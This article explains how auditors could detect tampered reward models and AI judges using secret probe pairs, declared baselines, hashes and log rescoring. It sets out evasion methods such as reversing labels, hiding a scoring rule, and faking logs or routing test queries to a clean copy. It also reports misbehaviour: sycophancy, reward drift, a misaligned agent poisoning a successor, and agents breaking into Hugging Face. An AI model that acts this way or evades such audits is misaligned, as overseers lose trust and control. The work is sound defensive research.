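# Auditing reward models and AI judges for altered preferences with secret probe sets

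## What reward models do and how a probe audit works

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores late in training to decide which kinds of answers the model should produce more often. The developer's preferences about honesty, tone, politics and safety reach the finished product partly through these scores, so someone who secretly changed the scores could change the product. A secret probe audit is a proposed check for such changes. An auditor keeps a confidential set of prompts, each with two candidate answers, scores the answers with the current reward model, and looks for preferences that differ from those the developer has put on record.

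### How a reward model learns, and what it does to the policy

A language model learns first from a very large body of text and then from examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward determines which behavior becomes more frequent. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described this process in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its answers, and updates the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

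People cannot read and rate every answer in a training run, so developers train a reward model to do it in their place. They start from preference pairs: for each prompt a labeller, who may be a person or another AI system, sees two answers and marks the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical rule from the 1950s for getting a ranking out of paired comparisons:

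P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and r(x,a) is the score of answer a. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the margin, the first answer's score minus the second's. Saying that a reward model "prefers" an answer means only that it gives that answer the higher score.

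In an invented example, a hospital manager asks whether to renew a contract with a software supplier, Halden Systems, after a serious outage. Answer a recommends getting competing bids first, and answer b recommends renewing at once. If the reward model scores a at 1.7 and b at 0.5, the margin is 1.2, and σ(1.2) = 1/(1 + 0.301), or about 0.77. The model in effect predicts that a labeller would choose a about 77 times in 100. A margin of zero would mean even odds, and −1.2 would mean about 23 in 100.

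Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probability to the choices labellers made. For each pair, the procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(margin), where the margin is the score of the answer the labeller chose minus the score of the other answer. It then changes the model to reduce the total penalty. The strength of the push to increase a pair's margin equals one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the hospital example, this is 0.23 if the labeller chose a and 0.77 if the labeller chose b. Because training follows the recorded labels, someone can tamper with the model without changing any code, for example by reversing the labels on pairs about Halden Systems to teach it the opposite preference.

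The margin also affects the next stage, where developers commonly train the policy to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under the best possible policy for this objective, the odds of writing a over b are the starting odds multiplied by e^(margin/β). If β is 0.5 and the starting odds are even, a margin of 1.2 gives odds of 11 to 1 for answer a, while a margin of −0.6 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1 for answer b. Real training stops short of this optimum, so these figures only illustrate the effect, but a modest shift in the margin can cause a large shift in what the policy writes.

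OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward signal accidentally led the company's models to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The signal was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Investigators compared answers to the same task and found that in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. A deliberately implanted preference could spread in the same way, which would make it more damaging and perhaps also easier to notice.

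Training runs often combine several reward signals, and how they are combined also affects the model's behavior. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI reported that it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes together had weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery. An audit that scores each reward model alone would miss a change in the weights between them.

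### AI judges

Some scores come from an AI judge, a language model that scores or ranks answers according to a written prompt or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one kind of task. Some developers also write a constitution, a longer statement of the principles their models should follow, and have a judge apply it to pairs of answers. Developers can use the judge's verdicts directly as rewards or as labels for training a reward model. Changing a judge's preferences may not require training, because editing one sentence of the rubric can be enough.

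*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), for example, used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, to judge 450 pairs of items under a fixed rubric. The judge received each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, because a judge's verdict can depend on which item comes first. Each presentation used a new session that contained none of the earlier answers. The paper used the verdicts only to check its own labels and didn't train a model on them, but a developer could use the same setup to produce rewards.

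*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists supplying the reward signal among the research tasks that leading companies are close to handing over fully to AI agents.

### Why an insider might alter the reward model

An insider who wants a language model to favour someone could tamper with either the policy itself or the reward model. Because the reward model scores every answer in its part of the training, one alteration affects a great many prompts and keeps acting for as long as training continues, whereas later training may wash out a direct edit to the policy. The reward model also gets little outside attention, since developers seldom release the ones behind their commercial products and outside testers mostly examine the finished policy. But altering it gives the insider less control, because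 the policy learns the preference through reinforcement learning, which may weaken it or, as with the goblins, make it appear in the wrong places.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that most of the data used in the later stages of training is private, so tampering with it generally requires someone inside the company. They think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public internet. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) and *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) both found that reward models trained on poisoned preference data stayed about as accurate on clean pairs, so routine accuracy tests offer little protection.

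Researchers worry most about tampering meant to give a model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal, the actor that a tampered model is meant to favour, might be a government, a company or a single executive.

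The position paper asks researchers to make the threat a priority. It notes that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that one deployed model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some political questions. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, places the greatest danger at the top of AI companies, where a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could have each generation of models build the same loyalty into the next. Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers and call insiders "moderately likely". They want particular scrutiny of executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Pistillo and colleagues list poisoning reward models among the ways a misaligned AI agent, one pursuing goals its developer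 did not intend, could corrupt its successor.

Some of the same people, and others, question how soon models could have secret loyalties or how easily these could be instilled. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a principal, though they expect this could change soon. Kwon argued in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* that a general loyalty is probably harder to instil than a backdoor, a fixed response to a fixed cue, because the model has to act in the principal's interests in situations the attacker never specified. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a little training should suffice because language models already have information about who the likely principals are and what they want. Neither Kwon nor the commenter had run the experiment that would settle the disagreement.

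In an online discussion of Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups*, one participant warned that anyone who thinks a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover should check that measures against human takeover don't make AI takeover more likely. The same participant welcomed extra audits of AI systems because they would help with both. A probe audit seems to do so, since it tests for altered preferences regardless of who or what altered them.

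Doubts about capability apply less to reward-model tampering than to secret loyalties in general. A policy can learn favouritism towards one company from the reward model's scores through ordinary reinforcement learning, without any scheming, and the goblins show that today's training already passes on preferences of about that size. A stronger objection is that inspecting the reward model may be unnecessary. Banerjee and Aarne consider a broad political bias straightforward to detect by questioning the finished model, and if they are right, there is little need to look for one in the reward model. The case for inspecting it therefore rests on narrow changes. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models that favoured one politician only when a user expressed certain extreme views. Audits based on the finished models' answers rarely caught the loyalty, but monitoring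 the training data did identify poisoned examples. However, the models learned the loyalty from example answers, not from a reward model.

### The audit in five steps

The proposed audit runs as follows.

1. Declare. The developer puts on record the reward model, or the written statement of its preferences, that later versions have to match. This is the declared baseline.
2. Write probes. The auditor writes probe pairs, each made of one prompt and two candidate answers, and groups them into probe families that test the same preference, such as the treatment of one named person or company. Few people may see them, because an insider who knew the probes could train the reward model to pass.
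3. Score. The auditor runs the current reward model over every pair and records the margins. The full list of margins is the model's behavioral fingerprint.
4. Compare. The auditor sets this fingerprint beside that of the baseline. A pair on which the preferred answer has changed is a flip. Smaller shifts count too if a whole family moves the same way.
5. Investigate. The auditor and the developer trace the difference to a cause, which may be tampering, a mistake or a legitimate decision that nobody wrote down.

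The hospital manager's question can serve as a probe pair. Suppose the declared baseline gives the scores already mentioned and the audited model gives new ones:

| | Score of a (get bids) | Score of b (renew at once) | Margin | Predicted chance that a labeller picks a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared baseline | 1.7 | 0.5 | +1.2 | 77% |
| Audited model | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 35% |

The pair has flipped, and its margin has fallen by 1.8. The auditor needs a control, so the same family includes the same question and answers with another invented supplier, Marlow Software, in place of Halden. If Marlow's margin has gone only from 1.1 to 1.0, the scoring of general contract advice has hardly changed, and the name Halden accounts for nearly all of the difference. That would justify looking further, but it wouldn't prove tampering. Two untampered training runs on the same data produce slightly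 different scores, so the auditor also wants clean retrains, which are reward models trained again by the declared recipe without tampering, to measure how much margins normally vary. The flip may also have an innocent cause, such as new labels that reflect a repaired product.

Auditors most fear a targeted change, which alters preferences only on a narrow topic, entity or trigger. A trigger is a word, phrase or circumstance that activates an implanted preference. Probes about hospital suppliers will not detect a preference about one politician. In his essay, Kwon notes that an attacker can choose almost any string of characters as a trigger, but only a finite number of people and organisations have the means and motive to become principals, so defenders can write tests for each. He adds that each of these tests takes more work than checking for a known trigger, because favouritism shows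 only across many situations.

No published study seems to have carried out all five steps of this proposed audit on a deliberately altered reward model, although a company could have done so privately. Researchers have tested parts of it. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the preference labels for some reward models, then measured safety and general chat separately. Its results bear on whether a comparison by category can expose a targeted change, but it used no secret probes or declared baseline. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) scores the same pair with and without a trigger and checks whether the preference reverses. This is the simplest form of the scoring step, and it is much easier because the tester already knows the trigger. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) includes a comparison with a baseline, but it uses answers sampled from a policy. It drew 512 answers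 to each of 200 prompts and looked for a distinct cluster of biased, highly scored answers, which appeared in the tampering policy but not in the baseline.

OpenAI's investigation of its models' use of "goblin" and "gremlin" comes closest to a probe audit at a working company. OpenAI compared scores for answers to the same task that differed in their use of the suspect words. The investigators already knew which words to look for. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of both words and asked to include them in an earlier check of the model's verbal tics. Some months later, staff and users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

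## Declaring the baseline and confirming which model is in use

An auditor who finds a flip needs to know exactly what produced the two margins. Code prepares a reward model's input and adjusts its output, and a training run may add the model's score to several others. An insider could alter the model, the code or the way scores are combined, so the declared baseline has to cover all three. The auditor also has to check that the model being probed is the one that supplies rewards in training.

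### What the developer puts on record

The central item in the baseline is the reward model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its scores. The developer keeps the weights file and records its hash, a short string that a standard procedure such as SHA-256 computes from the file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash. If the developer keeps only the hash, nobody can later run new probes on the old model.

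The declaration also has to list every reward model in the training run. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "portfolio blindness" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies. This happens when an audit examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. A company that declared one clean reward model but also used a second, undeclared one would easily pass a probe audit.

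The next component is the scoring code, which turns the model's raw output into a reward. It may cap extreme scores, subtract a penalty for long answers or rescale all scores. An insider could leave the weights unchanged and add one line that raises the score of any answer recommending Halden Systems, the invented supplier from the hospital example. An auditor who loaded the weights with a clean copy of the code would miss this change.

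The developer also records the input template, which is the fixed text around the prompt and answer, including the markers that separate speakers and any standing instructions. Tiny mismatches in text can make the same model look like a different one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compared a language model on a commercial service with their own copy of it. One of their tests, which compares texts character by character, reported a difference in every trial. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, and restoring it lowered the rate to about 21%. A stray space in a reward model's input could cause a similar false alarm, and an auditor without the template might spend weeks investigating it.

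If training adds several scores together, the declaration has to include each score's weight. Suppose the main reward model gives the hospital manager's probe pair a margin of +1.2 in favour of getting competing bids, while a second signal, trained on users' approval, gives −1.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined margin is 0.84 − 0.45 = +0.39. With equal weights, it is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the preference reverses although neither model has changed. OpenAI suspected a shift of this kind in its overly flattering April 2025 update. The developer should also record how it rescales the scores before adding them, since doubling the scale of one score has the same effect as doubling its weight.

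For an AI judge, the developer records the full prompt or rubric and the exact version of the underlying language model. Recording the prompt matters because insiders sometimes change it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Recording the model's name alone isn't enough. The paper also reports that on 29 January the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. If a developer had been using the old model as a judge, their code would have kept requesting the same name while the new model did the judging.

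The developer should also record the judge's sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the judge chooses each word, the number of verdicts collected per pair, and the order in which the judge sees the answers. Without these settings, an auditor can't tell whether a different verdict comes from a changed judge or from chance. The record should give the exact temperature, even if it is close to zero. Setting it to zero reduces the randomness but doesn't always remove it, and Chauvin and colleagues found that many commercial services seem to behave differently at exactly zero than their behaviour at very low temperatures would suggest.

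Finally, the developer keeps a log of authorised updates. Each entry gives the date, the reason, the person who approved the change, the hashes before and after, and the preferences the developer expects to change. Without this log, a developer can respond to a flipped probe family by claiming that someone approved the change months ago, and an honest developer has no good way to prove it. The list of expected effects is useful because the developer writes it before seeing the audit's results. An insider with enough access could rewrite old entries, so the auditor should receive a copy, or at least a hash, of each entry as the developer makes it.

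The log will fill quickly, and a declaration that nobody updates would be out of date within months. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. They judge that assurance from testing a model decays faster than assurance from examining the systems or governance around it.

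### Choosing a baseline

The most precise baseline is a stored copy of the reward model that the auditor can run. If its margins differ from the current model's by more than rounding error, something has changed since the developer stored the copy.

A second option is an independent retrain, in which someone outside the original team trains a new reward model from the declared data by the declared recipe. The auditor has to allow for the ordinary variation between clean retrains and can compare only the margins, meaning the differences between the scores of two answers. The training penalty depends only on these margins, so adding the same constant to both scores leaves it unchanged, and two equally good retrains could score the same answer at 1.7 and at 4.2.

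The third baseline is a written statement of intended preferences. For the hospital example, it might say that advice on a contract must not depend on the supplier's name. The auditor can test this rule by swapping names, without comparing the model to an older one. The statement has to be specific enough to test, and a requirement that the model be "fair to businesses" is too vague.

Suppose an insider has made the reward model favour Halden. As before, the current model gives the Halden pair a margin of −0.6 and the matching pair about Marlow Software, the control, a margin of +1.0. Each baseline reveals the tampering under different circumstances:

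| What the insider did | Stored copy's margin for Halden | Retrain's margin for Halden | Test of the written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the weights after the declaration | +1.2, so the current model differs by −1.8 | +1.1, so it differs by −1.7 | Marlow and Halden differ by 1.6 |
| Edited the weights before the declaration | −0.6, no difference | +1.1, so it differs by −1.7 | Marlow and Halden differ by 1.6 |
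| Reversed labels in the data before the declaration | −0.6, no difference | −0.5, so it differs by only −0.1 | Marlow and Halden differ by 1.6 |

A stored copy doesn't work as a baseline if the insider acted before the declaration, because the copy already has the implanted preference. The auditor then subtracts −0.6 from −0.6 and gets zero. Writing more probes doesn't help, since the two models agree on all of them, including those about Halden. Worse, if someone later repaired the preference, the audit would flag the repair as an unexplained change.

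Developers can't count on catching such a problem before they declare the baseline. *Best-of-Venom* showed that a poisoned reward model can pass routine accuracy tests, so one can become the official baseline. Company leaders, the people Forethought worries about most, are also well placed to act before any audit begins.

Retraining avoids the problem if the insider altered the weights or the training code, but not if they altered the data. Reversed labels teach the new model the same preference as the old one. The same could happen if both models start from the same altered language model, since developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model. An auditor can reduce the risk from altered data by paying independent labellers to judge a sample of the preference pairs again, with extra pairs from topics where an insider would have something to gain.

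The written statement does best in the table, but the example makes it look more useful than it would usually be. Someone had to think of a rule about suppliers' names, and the auditor had to choose Halden as a name to test. A real statement will not cover most subjects, and it will seldom specify how large a margin is acceptable. It also reflects the wishes of whoever wrote it. If a chief executive writes in the statement that the model should praise the company's products, the audit will confirm that the model complies.

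The stored copy is the sensible choice for routine audits because it costs little to run and shows small changes clearly. But auditors should use it this way only after a retrain and a test against the written statement have given them some reason to trust it. A company that can afford only one retrain should probably do it at the first declaration.

### When a hash is enough

If nobody has authorised an update since the declaration, the auditor can compute the hash of the current weights and compare it with the one on record. A match means the files are identical. If the scoring code, template and settings also match, the model must give the same margins as before on every pair, apart from numerical noise. Probes then add almost nothing, and the hash is the stronger test because it also covers subjects for which nobody wrote a probe.

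This works only if the auditor hashes the file that the training system loads. A developer could keep an untouched copy in one folder and train with an altered one from another. A mismatch can also arise innocently, through what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The model stays the same, but the filters, prompts or routing around it change, so the audited setup no longer matches the one in use.

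The hash changes completely whether an insider implants a preference for Halden, an engineer runs one more harmless training step, or someone saves the same weights in a different format. A mismatch therefore doesn't show which of these happened, how far any margin moved or in whose favour.

An authorised update is supposed to change the model file, so the old hash cannot be used to check the new file. An update is also a convenient time to tamper with the model. An insider could slip a few hundred reversed labels about Halden into an approved batch of new data, and the resulting model would have a new hash and a manager's signature. The auditor then has to find out which preferences have changed and whether the update log accounts for them. This requires comparing the new model's behaviour with the old model's, which is the main reason to have probes.

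### Testing for a changed model through an interface

Auditors sometimes have no model file to hash. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often have only black-box access: they can send inputs and read outputs but can't inspect the model. A developer that rents its AI judge from another company is in the same position. Several research groups have built statistical tests that customers can use to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. These studies tested models that write text, so their results apply to this audit only by analogy.

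Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start with two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, a token being a word or piece of a word. They then compute a distance:

distance = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

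If both sets come from the same model, an answer is on average as similar to those in the other set as to those in its own, so the distance is close to zero. The researchers repeatedly draw both sets from the trusted copy to find out how large a distance chance alone can produce.

Simulations of the test used 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test's median power to detect altered models was 77.4%, where power is the share of trials in which a test detects a real difference. The alterations were watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to reduce computing costs. The test had much less power when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

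In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models. Running a model at 16-bit precision is a common and mostly harmless shortcut, so they flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the failing services differed from Meta's weights as much as a different language model would have. The test can't distinguish between a cost-saving measure, a mistake and a deliberate change.

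A dishonest provider that recognises test queries could send them to an unaltered copy of the model and everyone else's to the altered one. To make this harder, Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test uses ordinary questions from real users and sends each one to the service only once. For each of 100 questions, the researchers draw 100 answers from a trusted local copy of the model. They score every answer, including the service's, by how far down the local copy's list of likely next words its words appear, then rank the service's score among the other 100. A standard statistical test checks whether the service's ranks are spread evenly from bottom to top across all the questions, as they are when the models are the same.

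Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that used an altered model for anything from none to all of the queries, and averaged the test's power over that range. Average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider had added a hidden prompt that switches off safety rules, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantised to 4 bits. For 8-bit models it was between 0.05 and 0.13, close to a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so the test mostly missed them. They acknowledge that they hadn't tried the test against a provider with full knowledge of the method.

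Both tests are somewhat expensive to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring much cheaper by looking for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. At a temperature near zero, the model gives one fixed answer to nearly every prompt, and a slight change in the weights does not alter it. When two first words are almost equally likely, the same change can make one of them stop appearing. They find these prompts by sending the model many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers.

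With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed and unchanged models. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. At the same price, a version of Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61. The new method still scored 0.87 when the change was a single training step on one example. These experiments used small models, with at most 9 billion weights. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public record confirmed one of them, the replacement of the Mistral model.

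A cruder approach may be enough to detect large changes. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) distinguished language models by comparing simple features of their output, such as emotional tone.

Much of this procedure is unnecessary for a reward model. A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the tests need many samples to compare two distributions. A reward model gives nearly the same score each time it rates the same answer. If the declared model scored an answer 1.700 and the current system returns 1.742, that single query may be enough to show that something is different. Encouragingly, when Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, their test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials, not far above the 5% they had allowed for.

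If a developer's interface returns only the preferred answer without a score, as AI judges often do, an auditor can complement the tied prompts with pairs whose margins are close to zero. These pairs flip after the slightest change, which makes them useful for detecting that the model is different. They are poor evidence of an altered preference, though, because a pair with a margin of 0.01 may flip from rounding alone, so they belong in a set separate from the probe families.

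One of Gao and colleagues' experiments suggests that it may be fairly easy to detect that a tampered reward model has changed. They trained a Llama model further on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, the test detected the difference more than half the time, even though the new training was unrelated to the test prompts. Reversed labels about Halden might likewise shift scores on recipes and poetry by small amounts, which would reveal a change without identifying its subject. Because these tests respond to any change, a reward model that the developer updates every month would fail them every month.

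### Tying the probed model to the training run

If the hashes match and the probes find nothing, the auditor has established that the declared reward model is clean, but the policy may have learned from a different one. To test for this, the auditor can use the training logs, which record the prompt, answer and reward for each answer the policy writes. The auditor rescores a sample of these entries with the declared model and checks whether the new rewards match the logged ones.

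The developer first gives the auditor a hash of the complete log, so nobody can edit entries after learning which ones the auditor has chosen. The log should contain each reward model's raw score as well as the final reward. If it contains only the final reward, which includes length penalties and other adjustments, the auditor has to recompute it from the declared code and combination weights, and any error in doing so will look like a discrepancy.

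The scores won't agree to the last digit. Computers round at every step of a long calculation, so the result depends on the order of the steps, which can vary with the type of processor and the number of requests the machine handles at once. Many systems do much of the calculation in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent numbers between 1 and 2 only in steps of about 0.008. The auditor measures this noise before looking for discrepancies. In a hypothetical case, she scores 1,000 entries twice with the declared model, using different machines and batch sizes. The largest difference between the two scores for an entry is 0.012, so she sets the tolerance at 0.02.

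She then rescores a sample from the log, which includes these four entries:

| Logged answer | Logged reward | Rescored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a news article | 0.842 | 0.846 | −0.004 |
| Short computer program | −1.310 | −1.301 | −0.009 |
| Advice to renew with Halden at once | 1.500 | 0.498 | +1.002 |
| Advice to get bids before renewing with Halden | 0.900 | 1.703 | −0.803 |

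The differences in the first two rows are well inside the tolerance. Those for the two Halden answers are at least 40 times the tolerance and in opposite directions, which rounding can't explain. A second reward model, or a special rule in the code, must have scored them during training. If every logged reward were instead higher by exactly 0.15, the likely cause would be an undeclared adjustment in the scoring code, which would leave the margins unchanged. Irregular differences across the whole sample would suggest different weights or a wrong template.

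The less often the other model was used, the more entries the auditor needs to sample. If it scored a fraction f of the entries, a random sample of n entries misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^n. For f = 1%, a sample of 300 misses with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. But if only one entry in 10,000 is about Halden, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none, and the auditor would need about 30,000 entries to reduce that chance to 5%. A sample that large is practical because scoring an existing answer takes far less computing than writing one. She can also search the log for the names in her probe families and rescore every match, preferably on her own machine, where the developer can't see which names she looks for.

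Rescoring can miss tampering by an insider who controls the training system, because they could train the policy on altered rewards and write the clean model's scores in the log. To test for this, the auditor can replay a short stretch of training. She loads a saved version of the policy, applies the logged answers and rewards, and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. Replaying requires far more access and computing power than rescoring, and numerical noise builds up with each step, so it suits a few spot checks better than a whole run.

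### What access outside auditors need

Hashing, rescoring and retraining all require access that few outsiders have today. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, each giving auditors more access and supporting more confident conclusions than the last. The levels cover a company's safety and security as a whole. The paper's list of the kinds of access auditors may need, which is described as incomplete, does not include reward models. An auditor who wants to probe one should therefore name it in the contract.

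At the lowest level, auditors have access to several versions of a model through an interface for a few weeks or months, and they largely trust the company's written statements about training. They might run probes if the company also gave them access to the reward model, but they couldn't connect that reward model to a training run. The second level adds samples of training logs, parts of the training data and interviews with staff. Auditors repeat some of the company's internal tests and develop "statistical model signatures" to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. This is roughly the access that rescoring requires, though a language model's signature would not by itself identify the reward model used to train it.

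An independent retrain requires the complete preference data. Auditors receive this data only at the third level, which also gives them full access to all models and to logs with cryptographic proof of their origin. The fourth level is for cases where the company may be actively deceiving its auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They estimated that both might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon. They also estimated that a second-level audit would cost about $1 million or more.

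The level of audit needed depends on who is suspected. At the second level, the auditors still assume that the company isn't deceiving them, and Brundage and colleagues say such an audit would miss sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs. It could plausibly catch an engineer who tampered with a reward model against the company's wishes, but it would have much more trouble catching a chief executive who can decide which logs the auditors see.

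Companies have reasons to refuse deep access, since weights and training data are valuable and a leak could be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments in which auditors can run tests without taking anything away. These environments should also prevent the company from watching the tests, which is necessary to keep a probe set secret. If a company withholds access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do.

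A company might offer to run the probes itself and send the auditor the scores. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested a similar situation with 1,500 small classifiers, simple models that sort inputs into two groups. The simulated developer reported either a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for telling the two apart, and the layers closest to the input helped most. These classifiers are far smaller than a modern reward model, but the result supports the view that the auditor should run the model herself instead of accepting a list of scores.

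Recent practice falls well short of this. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't have run a probe audit.

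An internal audit team could have closer access to the material. Gomez and colleagues propose one that reports directly to the board and has access to logs, code and test results, though they acknowledge that in-house auditors raise more doubts about independence than outside ones. The work could therefore be split, with the internal team storing the weights and replaying parts of the training, and an outside auditor holding the hashes and the secret probes and choosing which log entries to rescore.

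## Writing the probe pairs

With a baseline on record, the auditor needs pairs of answers to score. Since 2024 researchers have published several large sets of such pairs to find out which reward models are good. An auditor can learn a lot from how they built these sets, but she needs to know whether one particular reward model has changed.

### What public test suites contain

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled the first widely used suite. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four categories:

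- Chat (358 prompts) mostly sets an answer from a strong language model against one from a weaker model.
- Chat Hard (456) includes many worse answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different question.
- Safety (740) covers dangerous requests, where a refusal is the better answer, and harmless requests that contain an alarming word, where a refusal is the worse one.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct mathematics and computer code against versions with errors.

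The reward model scores each answer separately and gets a win if the better answer has the higher score. Its accuracy is the percentage of wins, so guessing gives 50%. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5. The best model in the 2024 results, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) released the successor, *RewardBench 2*, a year later. They wanted prompts that no developer had seen, so they took about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots. They also checked for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

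| Category | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise | How the researchers checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | A correct solution | Majority vote among models, then a person |
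| Safety | 450 | When to refuse a harmful request | Written rubrics, then a person |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question the user asked | A person checked the method, not each answer |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally right answers | A person |

Some of their methods for writing test items are useful to an auditor. For the precise instructions, they took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, to avoid comparing a well-written answer that broke the rule with a poor one that obeyed it. For Factuality, they prompted models to insert subtle errors into some answers and collected natural mistakes in others. Reward models detected the inserted errors more easily. A probe whose worse answer contains a planted flaw may therefore be easier than anything in the reward model's training.

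Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new suite than on the old one. The best in the published table, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

The Ties category comes closest to what an audit needs. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Malik and colleagues score a reward model on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and on whether the gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a model gives 2.1 to red, 1.9 to green, 1.6 to violet and 0.4 to a wrong answer, brown. The gap is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 and the spread is 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5, so the model passes both tests. If someone then trained it to favour green, raising green's score to 3.0, every right answer would still beat brown and the model's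 accuracy would stay perfect. But the spread would now be 1.4, which is larger than the gap of 1.2, so the model would fail the second test.

### What accuracy on pairs leaves out

A reward model can score the better answer higher for more than one reason. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model gave 1.23 to a short, accurate answer about mitochondria and −0.92 to a long, muddled one. This counts as a correct choice, but the pair doesn't show whether the model responded to accuracy, brevity or both.

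Their suite, MRMBench, tests six qualities separately: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It does so by looking inside the reward model. A typical reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, which we can write as h. A final layer then multiplies h by a set of weights w to produce the score:

r(x,a) = h(x,a) · w

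Huo and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a small classifier to predict from h whether people rated the answer as, say, harmful or harmless. If the classifier does well on new answers, h contains information about harm. The harmlessness classifier was right only 54.5% of the time for the reward model UltraRM-13B, little better than guessing, but 78.1% of the time for a Llama 2 chat model that hadn't been trained as a reward model.

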